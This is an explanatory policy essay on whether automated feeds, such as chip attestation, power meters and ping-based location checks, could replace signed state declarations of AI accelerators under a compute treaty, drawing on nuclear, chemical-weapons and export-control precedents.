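# Can automated data feeds replace signed state declarations of AI compute?

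## What compute declarations and automated feeds are

A compute declaration is a state's official statement of its AI accelerators, the facilities that hold them and planned changes. Accelerators are specialised chips, such as data-center GPUs, that companies use to train and run large AI models. An automated feed is a stream of machine-generated readings about the same chips or sites, sent without a person approving each one. If states agreed to limit or watch AI development, each could use declarations or feeds to find out how many accelerators the others had and where.

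No treaty requires a state to declare its AI compute, the computing power that accelerators supply. Compute declarations between states have so far been designed only on paper, in a small number of research proposals. Firms report on chips under some US export-control rules, and there is longer experience with declarations in other fields.

### Why an agreement would count chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips rather than relying only on satellite images to find rivals' data centers. They warn that secret data centers may be difficult to find, even though large ones are hard to hide. They also expect distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, to keep improving, so a state could break a limit without building a large site. A modest holding, such as 5,000 chips, could join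 others in a large run, so they conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers too. Chips also pass through a narrow supply chain that outsiders can monitor.

The method starts with a count of chips. Either states report their chips and inspectors visit to confirm the numbers, or inspectors watch the fabrication plants and record chips as they leave. Security cameras or mechanisms on the chips then monitor the known stock. Any error in the first count persists, because cameras only cover chips that somebody has already found.

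The chip count also matters when inspectors check what the chips have been doing. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data center keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets a verifier check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Suppose an invented country, State A, declares ten sites with 50,000 chips each. Each site would have 36 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If verifiers confirm that 35 million of one site's chip-hours went to legitimate work, only one million are left to explain. But if that site really holds 55,000 chips, it has another 3.6 million chip-hours that the calculation leaves out.

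### What a compute declaration would list

A useful declaration would list sites, chip types and counts, owners, transfers, and planned construction. State A's declaration would have ten rows, a total of 500,000 accelerators, and a note that the state plans to add 30,000 a month, or 3,000 per site.

A declaration should give the type of chip as well as the count, because accelerators differ greatly in performance. A treaty that counted only chips would miss a state that replaced its old accelerators with the same number of much faster ones. US regulators already take performance into account. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a US export rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to data centers that give companies from arms-embargoed countries, including China, "significant" computing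 power. The threshold is 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, added up over all the chips involved, including chips in separate data centers that operate as a linked whole.

A requirement that a state declare "its accelerators" could cover the chips on its territory or the chips that its companies own anywhere. If a US company runs a data center in Malaysia, the first reading puts those chips in Malaysia's declaration and the second puts them in the United States'. Unless the treaty specifies which reading applies, both states might list them, or neither might. The November 2026 rule uses both location and ownership. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts chips destined for companies with US headquarters if whoever ships or transfers the chips reports on them. For a treaty, it is probably simplest to declare chips by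 territory and name the owner in each row, so that the body receiving the declarations (the inspectorate) can match entries across countries.

Declared transfers let the inspectorate check that a site's opening stock, plus arrivals, minus departures and retirements, equals its closing stock, and that a shipment that leaves one site turns up at another. Declared construction plans show the other parties what to expect, which they can compare with the building work they see.

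A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. State A might report a wrong number for one of its ten declared sites, or it might report all ten correctly and omit an eleventh.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between declared and undeclared uses of compute. It covers large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips over several months. For declared uses, verifiers would confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared uses, verifiers would account for all activity at known data centers and establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checking, three that rely on technology and three that rely on people (whistleblowers,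 interviews and national intelligence). Baker and colleagues think the technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research advances substantially.

The main proposals therefore begin with a claim by the party under inspection and then test it. Baker and colleagues define "declared" as self-reported, preferably through technology that protects confidential information. A log produced by a data center's machines could meet that definition without a minister's signature.

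### The nearest existing practice

The closest thing to a running inventory of AI chips in foreign data centers came from US export control. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, extended its validated end-user programme to data centers. The programme lets a foreign operator that the US government has vetted in advance receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The price of that convenience was a set of reporting duties, which the Bureau printed in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. Twice a year, each approved operator had to submit, as appropriate:

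- a record of its current inventory of eligible items received
- the dates on which it received them, and who took delivery
- a description of how it was using its compute
- a list of current customers, with a description of what each one used

The report for January to June was due on July 15 and the report for July to December on January 15. Companies that re-exported chips to approved data centers also filed half-yearly reports, which gave the recipient's name and address, the destination, and the quantity, value and export classification of the goods. The Bureau could therefore compare the shipments these companies reported with the chips the operator said it held. It could also demand records and review them on site.

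The rule treated the information in an operator's application as a continuing representation, so in addition to reporting on fixed dates, the operator had to tell the Bureau promptly of any material change. This relied on the operator to notice the change and report it.

These reports resemble a compute declaration in content, but firms rather than states filed them, and only with the US government. The host country gave Washington assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology but did not vouch for any inventory. The Bureau expected about ten applications, and the reports covered only approved operators and the controlled items they had received, so they could not add up to a national total. The United States reported nothing in return. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its authorisation, which is a commercial penalty, whereas a false state declaration would put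 a government in breach of a treaty.

It is unclear whether the half-yearly duty still stands. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. According to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the rule also updated the data-center authorisation. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, and it did not enforce it in the meantime. The rule's text stayed in the code of regulations, but the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Bureau reminded exporters that the regulations from before the Diffusion Rule remained in place. If so, the 2024 reports were probably still due this summer.

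On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. It also amended part 748 of the regulations, which contains the validated end-user programme. Undoing the Diffusion Rule's changes could restore the 2024 text or end the data-center programme altogether. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter article, reports that the Bureau removed the data-center framework. Elsewhere, though, the article mentions only the programme's caps, and removing those would be a smaller change. Morrison Foerster describes the new rule as removing "most of" the Diffusion Rule, which doesn't settle the point. The duty has probably lapsed, but a newsletter is weak authority for that, and a drafter who wants to cite the programme as law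 still in force should first read the current section 748.15.

The new rule attaches its own reporting duty to the exemption for US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exporter, re-exporter or transferor files the reports. Gayed says they are monthly, with the first cycle beginning on December 1, 2026. If so, US practice has moved from half-yearly reports by the firm that holds the chips to monthly reports by the firm that ships them. The reports still go from private companies to one government.

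### What an automated feed is

A household electricity meter that sends its reading to the utility every 15 minutes is an automated feed. Nobody at the house signs the reading or looks at it before it is sent. A feed for AI compute could come from power meters in the data center, devices that tap the network cables between accelerators, or security features in the accelerators themselves. Baker and colleagues discuss all three, and note that some chip security features are already common but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the other technologies.

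At State A's first site, a reading might consist of the instrument's serial number, the time, a value (such as power in megawatts or the number of chips that responded to a query) and a cryptographic code that reveals any later alteration. The inspectorate's computers would receive thousands of readings a day and compare them with the site's row in the declaration. If the declaration lists 50,000 accelerators and 53,000 respond, the inspectorate has a discrepancy, meaning a difference that nobody has yet explained. The extra 3,000 may simply be the accelerators that State A adds at each site every month.

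People still influence a feed's output, even though no one approves its readings. Engineers choose where the instruments go, install and calibrate them, and write the software that converts megawatts into an estimated number of chips. The feed covers only the places where someone has installed an instrument.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

Lawyers and computer-security engineers both use the word "attestation", but for acts that have little in common. In a state attestation, an authorised official vouches, in the state's name, that a declaration is correct and complete. State A's official would consult the ministries and companies concerned, then sign a sentence to that effect under the ten rows. The sentence covers matters that no instrument measured, including whether an eleventh site exists.

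A remote attestation is a cryptographic message by which a chip proves its identity and software state. The manufacturer places a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and keeps a matching public key that anyone can use to check the chip's messages. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number so that no one can replay an old message. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it is running, combines it with the random number and signs the result with its private key. The verifier checks the signature against the public key, and the fingerprint against a list of approved software.

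Engineers call the output of this exchange a signature, but no official vouches for anything in it. The signature's strength depends on keeping the private key secret. Scher and Thiergart, who discuss chips that would attest to their own location, name protection of this key as the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's position. Even if every key were secure, 500,000 valid messages from State A's ten sites would establish that 500,000 genuine accelerators had responded, but would not be evidence about any chip that nobody queried.

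### What "replace" could mean

Suppose State A declares 500,000 accelerators on January 1 and then adds 30,000 a month, reaching 680,000 by the end of June. A proposal to replace its next signed declaration with an automated feed could mean any of the following.

- **The feed supplies the data.** State A's ministry stops asking ten site operators for their numbers and takes the 680,000 from the instruments. An official reviews the figure, adds whatever the instruments can't measure, such as construction plans, and signs. The feed has replaced some paperwork.
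- **The feed sets the timing.** State A still signs, but when the feed registers a change of an agreed size, and not only on fixed dates. The rule that turns the change into a duty is a trigger, and the signed change to the earlier declaration is an attested update. This resembles the prompt-notice duty in the US programme, except that the operator no longer decides whether anything worth reporting has happened.
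- **The feed takes over the legal effect of the signed statement.** The reading of 680,000 counts as State A's own declaration, and no official signs it. If the true number is 700,000, State A has misdeclared its compute through a figure that nobody in its government had seen.

The three meanings can apply separately. A clause can have the feed supply the data while an official still signs on fixed dates, or have the feed set the timing while site operators still count by hand. It could also give legal effect to a single automated reading each January 1 and July 1, which would remove the signature but keep the old delay. Only the third meaning ends state attestation, and a state that accepted it would need another way to vouch that its declaration is complete.

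## What a state's signature on a declaration does

An automated reading could take over the legal effect of a signed declaration only if it did everything the signature does. By signing, a state commits to a count on a given date and affirms that nothing exists beyond what it has listed. A false or missing entry is then a breach of the treaty. The state also puts its plans on record, has to check its own numbers, and gives inspectors a government authority to question. States have made official declarations under nuclear safeguards agreements since the 1970s and under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, so these effects can be tested against a long record, though none of it concerns computing power.

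### Where the legal force comes from

A state can bind itself by a statement alone. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and foreign minister announced that the atmospheric tests would stop. In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974 the Court held that these announcements bound France, although no treaty had required them and France had received nothing in return.

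The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, built on those judgments in its Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations. A public declaration can create an obligation if it shows the state's will to be bound, is made by someone with the power to commit the state, and has clear and specific terms. If the extent of the obligation is in doubt, the obligation is read narrowly. A state that has bound itself can't revoke the commitment arbitrarily.

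A compute declaration normally reports a fact and contains no promise. If State A declares that it had 500,000 accelerators at ten sites on January 1, it commits itself to nothing about January 2. If the number is wrong, State A has breached the treaty clause in which it agreed to declare its accelerators correctly and completely, not the declaration itself. The Commission also limited its study to statements that states make in the exercise of their general freedom to act, and excluded acts that rest on an express authorisation in international law, such as reservations to treaties. A declaration required by a treaty is closer to the excluded acts.

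The treaty clause matters more than the signature under the declaration. If states exchanged signed declarations under a non-binding political agreement, a false figure would be embarrassing but probably not unlawful.

The treaty should also say who signs. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit a state by virtue of their office, and the Commission accepts that a state may authorise other officials to do so within their own fields. A technology minister could therefore sign if the treaty or a formal notice named that office. Naming the office avoids the argument that the signer lacked authority, which the Commission found in an old dispute. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note later lost its validity under Colombian law because the minister had lacked the authority to make the commitment,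 but Colombia has not contested it internationally.

Someone with authority must decide to submit a declaration in the state's name, but it need not be signed on paper. The Commission treats the form of a unilateral declaration as unimportant, and national authorities can send their nuclear reports by post or over a secure electronic link. An official who reviewed a feed's total once a quarter and released it with a click would be making a state attestation, provided the treaty gave the click that meaning.

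### A count at a date

Non-nuclear-weapon states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), a state's first report must list its nuclear material as of the last day of the month in which its agreement takes effect. The state must send the report within 30 days of that date, and the agency uses it to establish and verify the state's opening inventory.

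A compute treaty could copy this rule. If the treaty took effect for State A on January 10, 2027, the declaration would describe its holdings on January 31 and reach the inspectorate by March 2. State A would declare 530,000 accelerators, though it would have about 560,000 by the time the declaration arrived. The figure would be out of date, but every site would have counted on the same day. If site operators instead counted on whichever day in January suited them, the total could be off by as much as 30,000 without anyone lying.

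The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives new parties 30 days to submit their first declaration. Some entries in it must go back to January 1, 1946 (Tanzman and Kellman, *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2000). A compute treaty might ask for purchases over the previous five years or so, which inspectors could compare with manufacturers' sales records. A single opening count would give them much less to compare.

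Recording a count at a given time is the signature's job that a machine comes closest to being able to do. Instruments can timestamp a reading more precisely than a ministry can, but they can't stop State A from disowning the reading later. Suppose the opening count is 530,000 accelerators, 30,000 more arrive in February, and inspectors find only 545,000 at the end of the month. If the opening count came from a meter that no official had endorsed, State A's easiest answer to the missing 15,000 is that the meter overcounted in January. If an official signed the 530,000, State A can still say the figure was a mistake, but it then admits that its declaration was incorrect.

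### The omission as the offence

Suppose a treaty caps State A at one million accelerators, and State A holds 550,000 but declares 500,000. State A is well under the cap but still in breach, because it promised a complete declaration. The inspectorate has to prove only that the missing chips exist and that the declaration omits them, not what they were computing or why State A left them out. This is a large practical advantage, since Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent technical checks on how chips have been used for some time.

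Nuclear practice has been more lenient than this logic suggests. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that when a state fails to declare nuclear material, the starting presumption is that the omission may be part of a plan to divert material to weapons, and the state must convince the agency otherwise. But the IAEA's Board of Governors did not find South Korea (2004) or Egypt (2005 to 2008) in "non-compliance", a finding that would have obliged it to report them to the UN Security Council. Both states had failed to declare material or activities, and the Board regarded the breaches as very serious. Carlson attributes them to weaknesses such as poor training and national regulators with too little independence. By 2022 the Board had found six states in non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), and the term still had no accepted definition.

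In the IAEA's system, an omission has been a breach but has not automatically brought the heaviest consequence. Similar discretion seems sensible for compute. If State A's declaration misses 3,000 accelerators at one site because a month's delivery was still in crates, the inspectorate should be able to settle the matter with a correction. If it finds an undeclared eleventh site with 50,000 accelerators, it should report the site to the parties. The drafters could set the threshold in the treaty, as a number of accelerators or total processing performance, instead of leaving it to a vote during a dispute.

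They also have to decide how to treat corrections. The IAEA advises states not to delay their first report just because they are unsure it is complete, since they can amend it as they find more material. This is good advice for an honest government that has never checked what its universities have in storage, but it also lets a dishonest one present each omission that inspectors discover as something to amend. One remedy would be to treat a correction more leniently if the state sends it before the inspectorate raises the issue.

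### Vouching that nothing else exists

The IAEA also distinguishes between a correct declaration and a complete one. Inspectors could visit State A's ten declared sites every week and still not know whether it has an eleventh.

Until the early 1990s, nuclear inspectors concentrated in practice on declared material at declared facilities. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) identifies the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme as the event that prompted stronger safeguards. In February 1992 the Board of Governors confirmed that the agency had the right and the duty to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, but the agency had few tools for finding undeclared material. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it.

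States that have accepted the protocol must update most of its declarations by May 15 each year, and they are supposed to write "nothing to declare" where they have no entry. An empty box would be ambiguous, since the official might have forgotten it or not asked anyone, whereas "nothing to declare" is a statement that can be false. For the same reason, the sentence that State A's official signs should say explicitly that State A has no other accelerators that the treaty requires it to declare.

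A government can vouch only for what it can know, and the Additional Protocol allows for this. States must declare fuel-cycle research that they fund, authorise or control. For certain sensitive private research outside those categories, they must only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. Companies own most of the accelerators, so if a compute treaty applied that standard to private holdings, the weaker duty would cover most of the chips. A firm duty to declare large holdings and a duty of effort for small ones would probably work better.

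The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to set such thresholds. It sorts chemicals into three schedules and requires the most detail about Schedule 1, which includes the nerve agents. A plant site that handles Schedule 2 chemicals becomes declarable above one kilogram, 100 kilograms or one tonne a year, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3 the threshold is 30 tonnes a year. States also declare most other large producers of organic chemicals, but give their output only as a range. Without thresholds, a complete declaration would have to cover every laboratory in the country, and no official could honestly sign it. State A might list each site with more than 1,000 accelerators separately and give a range for the total at smaller sites. The cut-off should be well below 5,000 accelerators, because Scher and Thiergart worry that a holding of that size could be used as part of a larger training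 run.

A state's signature vouches that a declaration is complete but does not prove it. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, it had to convince others that its account of the programme left nothing out. Mayhew and colleagues describe how the IAEA received "any time, anywhere" access, reconstructed the country's past nuclear activities and checked that all the weapons work had come to light and stopped. South Africa's declaration gave the inspectors a claim to test, but they needed the access to test it.

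### Plans and purposes

Other states also want to know what a state plans to do. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that declares chemical weapons must submit a general plan for destroying them. Each year, parties forecast their activities with scheduled chemicals for the coming year, at least 90 days before it begins for Schedule 1 and 60 days for Schedules 2 and 3. They must give 180 days' notice before changing a declared Schedule 1 facility. In nuclear safeguards, a state must tell the IAEA about a new facility as soon as it decides to build it or to authorise construction, whichever comes first. Under the Additional Protocol, it also declares its ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle once the responsible authorities have approved them.

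Information about a state's plans and purposes has to come from people. A power meter might show that one of State A's sites is working at full load, but a person has to state whether State A built the site for weather forecasting or for training large models. Inspectors can then look for signs that the statement is wrong.

A declared plan is harder to prove false than a declared inventory. If State A says that it will add 30,000 accelerators a month and then adds 45,000, it may have changed its mind. The forecast would not normally count as a promise to stop at 30,000 either, because the International Law Commission requires a unilateral statement to have clear and specific terms before it binds a state. If the parties want a forecast to have some legal force, they have to write that into the treaty, most simply by obliging State A to send an attested update before it exceeds the plan. The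 IAEA's rule about the decision to build is useful here because decisions leave dated documents. If State A's cabinet approved an eleventh site in March and a minister signed a declaration in April that mentioned only ten, the inspectorate could use the cabinet's record to show that the statement of plans was false when the minister made it.

### The work behind the signature

An official who signs a declaration for a whole country needs a source for the figures. Every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must run a national system of accounting for and control of nuclear material. In practice, the national authority needs the legal power to license holders of material, enforce the rules, and control imports and exports. Plant operators keep records, take physical inventories and report to the authority, which checks whether their data are correct and complete before reporting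 to the IAEA. The authority must also collect information from other parts of government. The IAEA gives the example of an education ministry that oversees university research and another ministry that regulates uranium mines.

For State A this would mean a law requiring data-center operators to report, customs records of imported accelerators, and an arrangement with the defence ministry covering the ministry's own machines. A feed directly from each site to the inspectorate would let State A skip all of this, but the government would then have no independent count to compare with the feed and no habit of asking what was missing. IAEA inspectors make full use of national systems and avoid duplicating their work, though they must also take their own measurements. A compute inspectorate with a small staff would want competent national systems for the same reason.

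The signature doesn't guarantee that the declaration was prepared well. Tanzman and Kellman warn that if many parties send late or inaccurate declarations, evidence of significant violations could be "lost in the noise" of technical non-compliance. For State A, an ordinary clerical error of 2% would be 10,000 accelerators, twice the size of the holding that worries Scher and Thiergart. A state could hide 10,000 accelerators much more safely under a treaty where errors of that size were routine.

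A signed declaration also lets inspectors write to the authority that submitted it when a figure looks odd, and expect an answer in the state's name. How far the state is responsible for a company that lied to that authority is a separate question of attribution. The authority remains answerable when its staff change, and the state remains answerable when its government changes, as Syria's case shows.

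### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to fully disclose and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq never satisfied the Council that it had complied, and inspections stopped in 1998. On November 8, 2002, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, reprinted in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, meaning that it had violated a provision essential to their purpose, and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to provide a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes, including any chemical, biological or nuclear work that it said was civilian.

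Under paragraph 4 of the resolution, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" failure to comply with the resolution and cooperate fully would constitute a further material breach, which the Council would then assess. On a strict reading, the "and" meant that a false declaration counted toward a breach but was not enough by itself. The summary at the top of the United Nations press release dropped the second condition, so that any false statement or omission would be a further material breach.

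Iraq delivered a declaration of more than 12,000 pages on December 7. UN inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 27 and March 18, according to the commentary *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002)* in an Oxford University Press collection. Iraq gave them prompt access, and they found no stockpiles of usable chemical or biological weapons. In a draft resolution published by CBS News, the United States and Britain accused Iraq both of false statements and omissions in its declaration and of failing to cooperate. The sponsors withdrew the draft without a vote before the invasion began on March 20, so the Council never decided whether the declaration was false, or whether a false declaration alone would have been enough.

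The permanent members also disagreed about who could report a breach and what would follow from one. The United States maintained that any member state could report one, while France, Russia and China mentioned only the inspectors. When the Council adopted the resolution, US and British delegates assured the others that it contained no automatic authority to use force, but they later argued that a further breach revived an authorisation from 1990. The Oxford commentary finds that position difficult to support. A compute treaty should therefore specify whether falsehood alone is a breach, who decides that a declaration is false, and what the other parties may then do.

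Resolution 1441 is also a poor template for an AI compute treaty because the Security Council imposed it on a country that had lost a war. The states with the most AI compute would negotiate as equals, and some of them could veto any Council resolution against themselves.

### Syria's declaration, 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients, all of which had been destroyed by January 2016. There was already reason to be cautious about its word, because the IAEA had found it in non-compliance with nuclear safeguards in 2011. From 2014, staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Convention's inspectorate, found gaps in the chemical declaration. Syria amended it repeatedly as they raised questions, many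 of which stayed open.

In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017, years after Syria had supposedly declared all its chemical weapons. The organisation's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what remained and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did not, and in April 2021, seven and a half years after that declaration, the member states suspended its right to vote.

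President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor has been correcting Syria's record on chemical weapons. The Syrian state news agency reports that the OPCW's Executive Council decided by consensus on July 9, 2026 to restore Syria's rights and privileges (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). It also reports that in September the new government was working with international inspectors to destroy previously undeclared chemical weapons (Hammoud, 2026, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*), and that by mid-October it had given the OPCW around 100,000 documents about the old programme (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). On November 24, according to the same agency, the OPCW's director-general commended Syria's cooperation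 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The government has good reason to blame its predecessor, but the OPCW could easily contradict a false account of its own decisions and of joint work with its inspectors, so the outline is probably right.

The original declaration was therefore incomplete for more than a decade. The OPCW suspected this for most of that time but could not establish what was missing. The documents arrived only after the government that made the declaration was gone.

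### Whether a false signature matters

A sceptic could argue from these cases that a signature is worse than useless. Syria signed a false declaration. Other governments did not believe Iraq's signed declaration, although the US-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles, which supported its central claim that it no longer had banned weapons. A government willing to hide weapons will also be willing to sign a false declaration. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a verification handbook (UNIDIR and VERTIC, 2003), says that a violator may also use the verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". On this view, a signature constrains only states that would have told the truth anyway and makes the others look more respectable, so the money would be better spent on instruments and inspectors.

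A state's signature on a declaration removes excuses, though the sceptic is right that it is no evidence of the facts. Suppose that State A hides 50,000 accelerators. If its only report was a data feed from its ten declared sites, every reading may have been accurate and State A has told no lie. It can say that nobody asked about an eleventh site, or that the instruments should have covered it. But if a minister signed a statement that no other accelerators existed, the state made a false claim on a known date, in breach of a duty it had accepted.

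Syria lost its vote in 2021 partly because of the undeclared weapons and the unresolved gaps in its declaration, and the duty to declare correctly and completely passed to the government that overthrew the signatories. As a punishment, though, the loss of a vote was mild and came very late. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that deterrence depends on whether a state cares about other states' disapproval and the action they might take, and Assad's government had shown that it could tolerate a good deal of disapproval. A signature will restrain State A more if State A has something to lose, such as access to imported accelerators that the other parties could cut off.

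The other parties would still have to prove the declaration false before they cut off anything. The proof has to come from another source, whether inspectors, defectors, captured archives or machines.

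## Which declared facts a machine can report

Machines could supply part of that proof, but only for some lines of a declaration. Accelerators and electricity meters can report a few facts directly, and analysts can infer a few more from the readings. Instruments can't measure other facts, such as a plan to build next year. In the table, "report" means that the reading is the declared fact, and "infer" means that someone has to work out the fact from a reading of something else.

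| Declared fact | What a machine can do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Report | Chips that have no built-in key |
| Chip count | Report a minimum | Chips that are off, in storage or outside the feed |
| Location | Infer, to about 20 miles at best | Which of two nearby buildings holds the chip |
| Power draw | Report | What the electricity was for |
| Use | Infer | The purpose of the work |
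| Owner | Not report | The legal owner and anyone behind it |
| Ultimate user | Not report | The customer behind a cloud account |
| Chips in storage or switched off | Not report | Whether a silent chip is idle, broken, sold or hidden |
| Transfers | Infer, if the chip answers again elsewhere | Sales in which the chip stays where it is |
| Planned construction | Not report | Everything, until building work starts |

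### Identity and count

Identity is the easiest fact for a machine to report. Many recent accelerators can identify themselves by remote attestation, so the inspectorate could count the chips that respond each day, which no team of inspectors could do by hand. The signed attestation messages can also identify each chip's model, from which the inspectorate could calculate total processing performance.

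Counting the chips that respond gives a minimum, whereas State A has to declare a total. A chip that is switched off doesn't respond, and some chips can't respond at all. Mark Dalton, a critic of chip tracking, points out in the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that some chips under US export control lack the secure enclave that holds attestation keys.

### How a ping-based location check works

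GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data center to reach a chip, and a false signal can fool the receiver, as AI Frontiers explains in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, argues for locating chips by timing a message instead. IAPS accepted that this is much less precise than GPS, but thought it harder to fake and still precise enough for export control.

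The check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a query.
2. The chip returns a signed reply, as in any remote attestation.
3. The landmark confirms which chip replied and notes how long the reply took.
4. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a landmark in State A's capital queries a chip at the first site and receives a valid reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the capital. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If the inspectorate knows that signing takes at least 0.4 milliseconds, it can subtract that time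 and lower the limit to 160 kilometres.

A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply shows little, because the chip may be in another country or the network may be busy. A cautious inspectorate would also calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, because a radio link can carry a signal faster than fibre. In the example, that widens the circle from 200 kilometres to 300.

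Several landmarks locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying a Tech Times summary, gives the accuracy as about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A signal in fibre travels 32 kilometres and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small delay can noticeably change the estimate. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports tracking, claims an accuracy of only about 50 miles in *The Chip Security Act*.

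Either figure would be enough to place a chip in Singapore rather than Shanghai, but not to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. A treaty under which states declare chips by territory therefore couldn't rely on pings near a border. Pings also couldn't show whether a chip was at one of State A's declared sites or in an undeclared hall ten miles away.

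### What the CSET study found

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) assessed location checks as a tool for enforcing US export controls. It judged each method by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, these mean that someone other than the chip's holder can confirm the result, the position is precise enough to use, the holder can't easily fake it, and the regulator can run the check again.

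Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, whose team compared ways to track AI chips. The team reviewed in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation (GPS, pings, and guesses from the networks a chip connects to). Only in-person inspections and pings met all four of the team's criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

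The team compared the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each would find per dollar. Inspections did not outperform pings in any scenario. This is a strong result for the question CSET asked, but a treaty inspectorate would want to learn more from a visit than whether chips had been diverted. Inspectors can open crates, count machines that are switched off and ask the site manager what a half-built hall next door is for.

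CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and, according to the R Street Institute, estimates that 39 to 500 landmarks are needed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of about $25,000 a year per server, which would put the servers at roughly $1 million to $12.5 million a year. That excludes the cost of staff to investigate each alarm and of the inspections that follow.

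The chips need changes too. The CSET team considered putting the signing function in software, hardware or firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip. Software is the cheapest and least secure option. Hardware is the most secure, but it can't help with chips already in use. State A already has 500,000 accelerators installed, so for years hardware signing would cover only the chips it adds each month. The team chose firmware as a compromise.

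CSET concludes that location checks would raise smugglers' costs and produce leads for investigators, but that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. A ping can't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Faked locations are a bigger problem for a treaty than for export control, because a smuggler has to deceive the regulator from inside someone else's country, while a state that wanted to cheat would control the buildings, the network operators and the customs service. If one of State A's chips seems to have moved, the inspectorate has a reason to ask about it, but if none does, that is only limited evidence that the chips have stayed in place.

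### Power and use

Other instruments are at very different stages of development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and rates each on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. The ratings for the monitoring group bear most directly on a declaration:

- **Cloud providers' billing and usage records:** deployable now, though one provider's records don't cover its rivals or machines that companies run for themselves.
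- **Power meters:** deployable now for rough detection of large computing sites, near-term for picking out AI work.
- **Software that recognises training runs from power, network and chip activity:** deployable now where the operator cooperates, near-term where the operator is trying to disguise the work.
- **Identity checks on cloud customers:** near-term.
- **Counters on the chip that total its calculations:** requires R&D.

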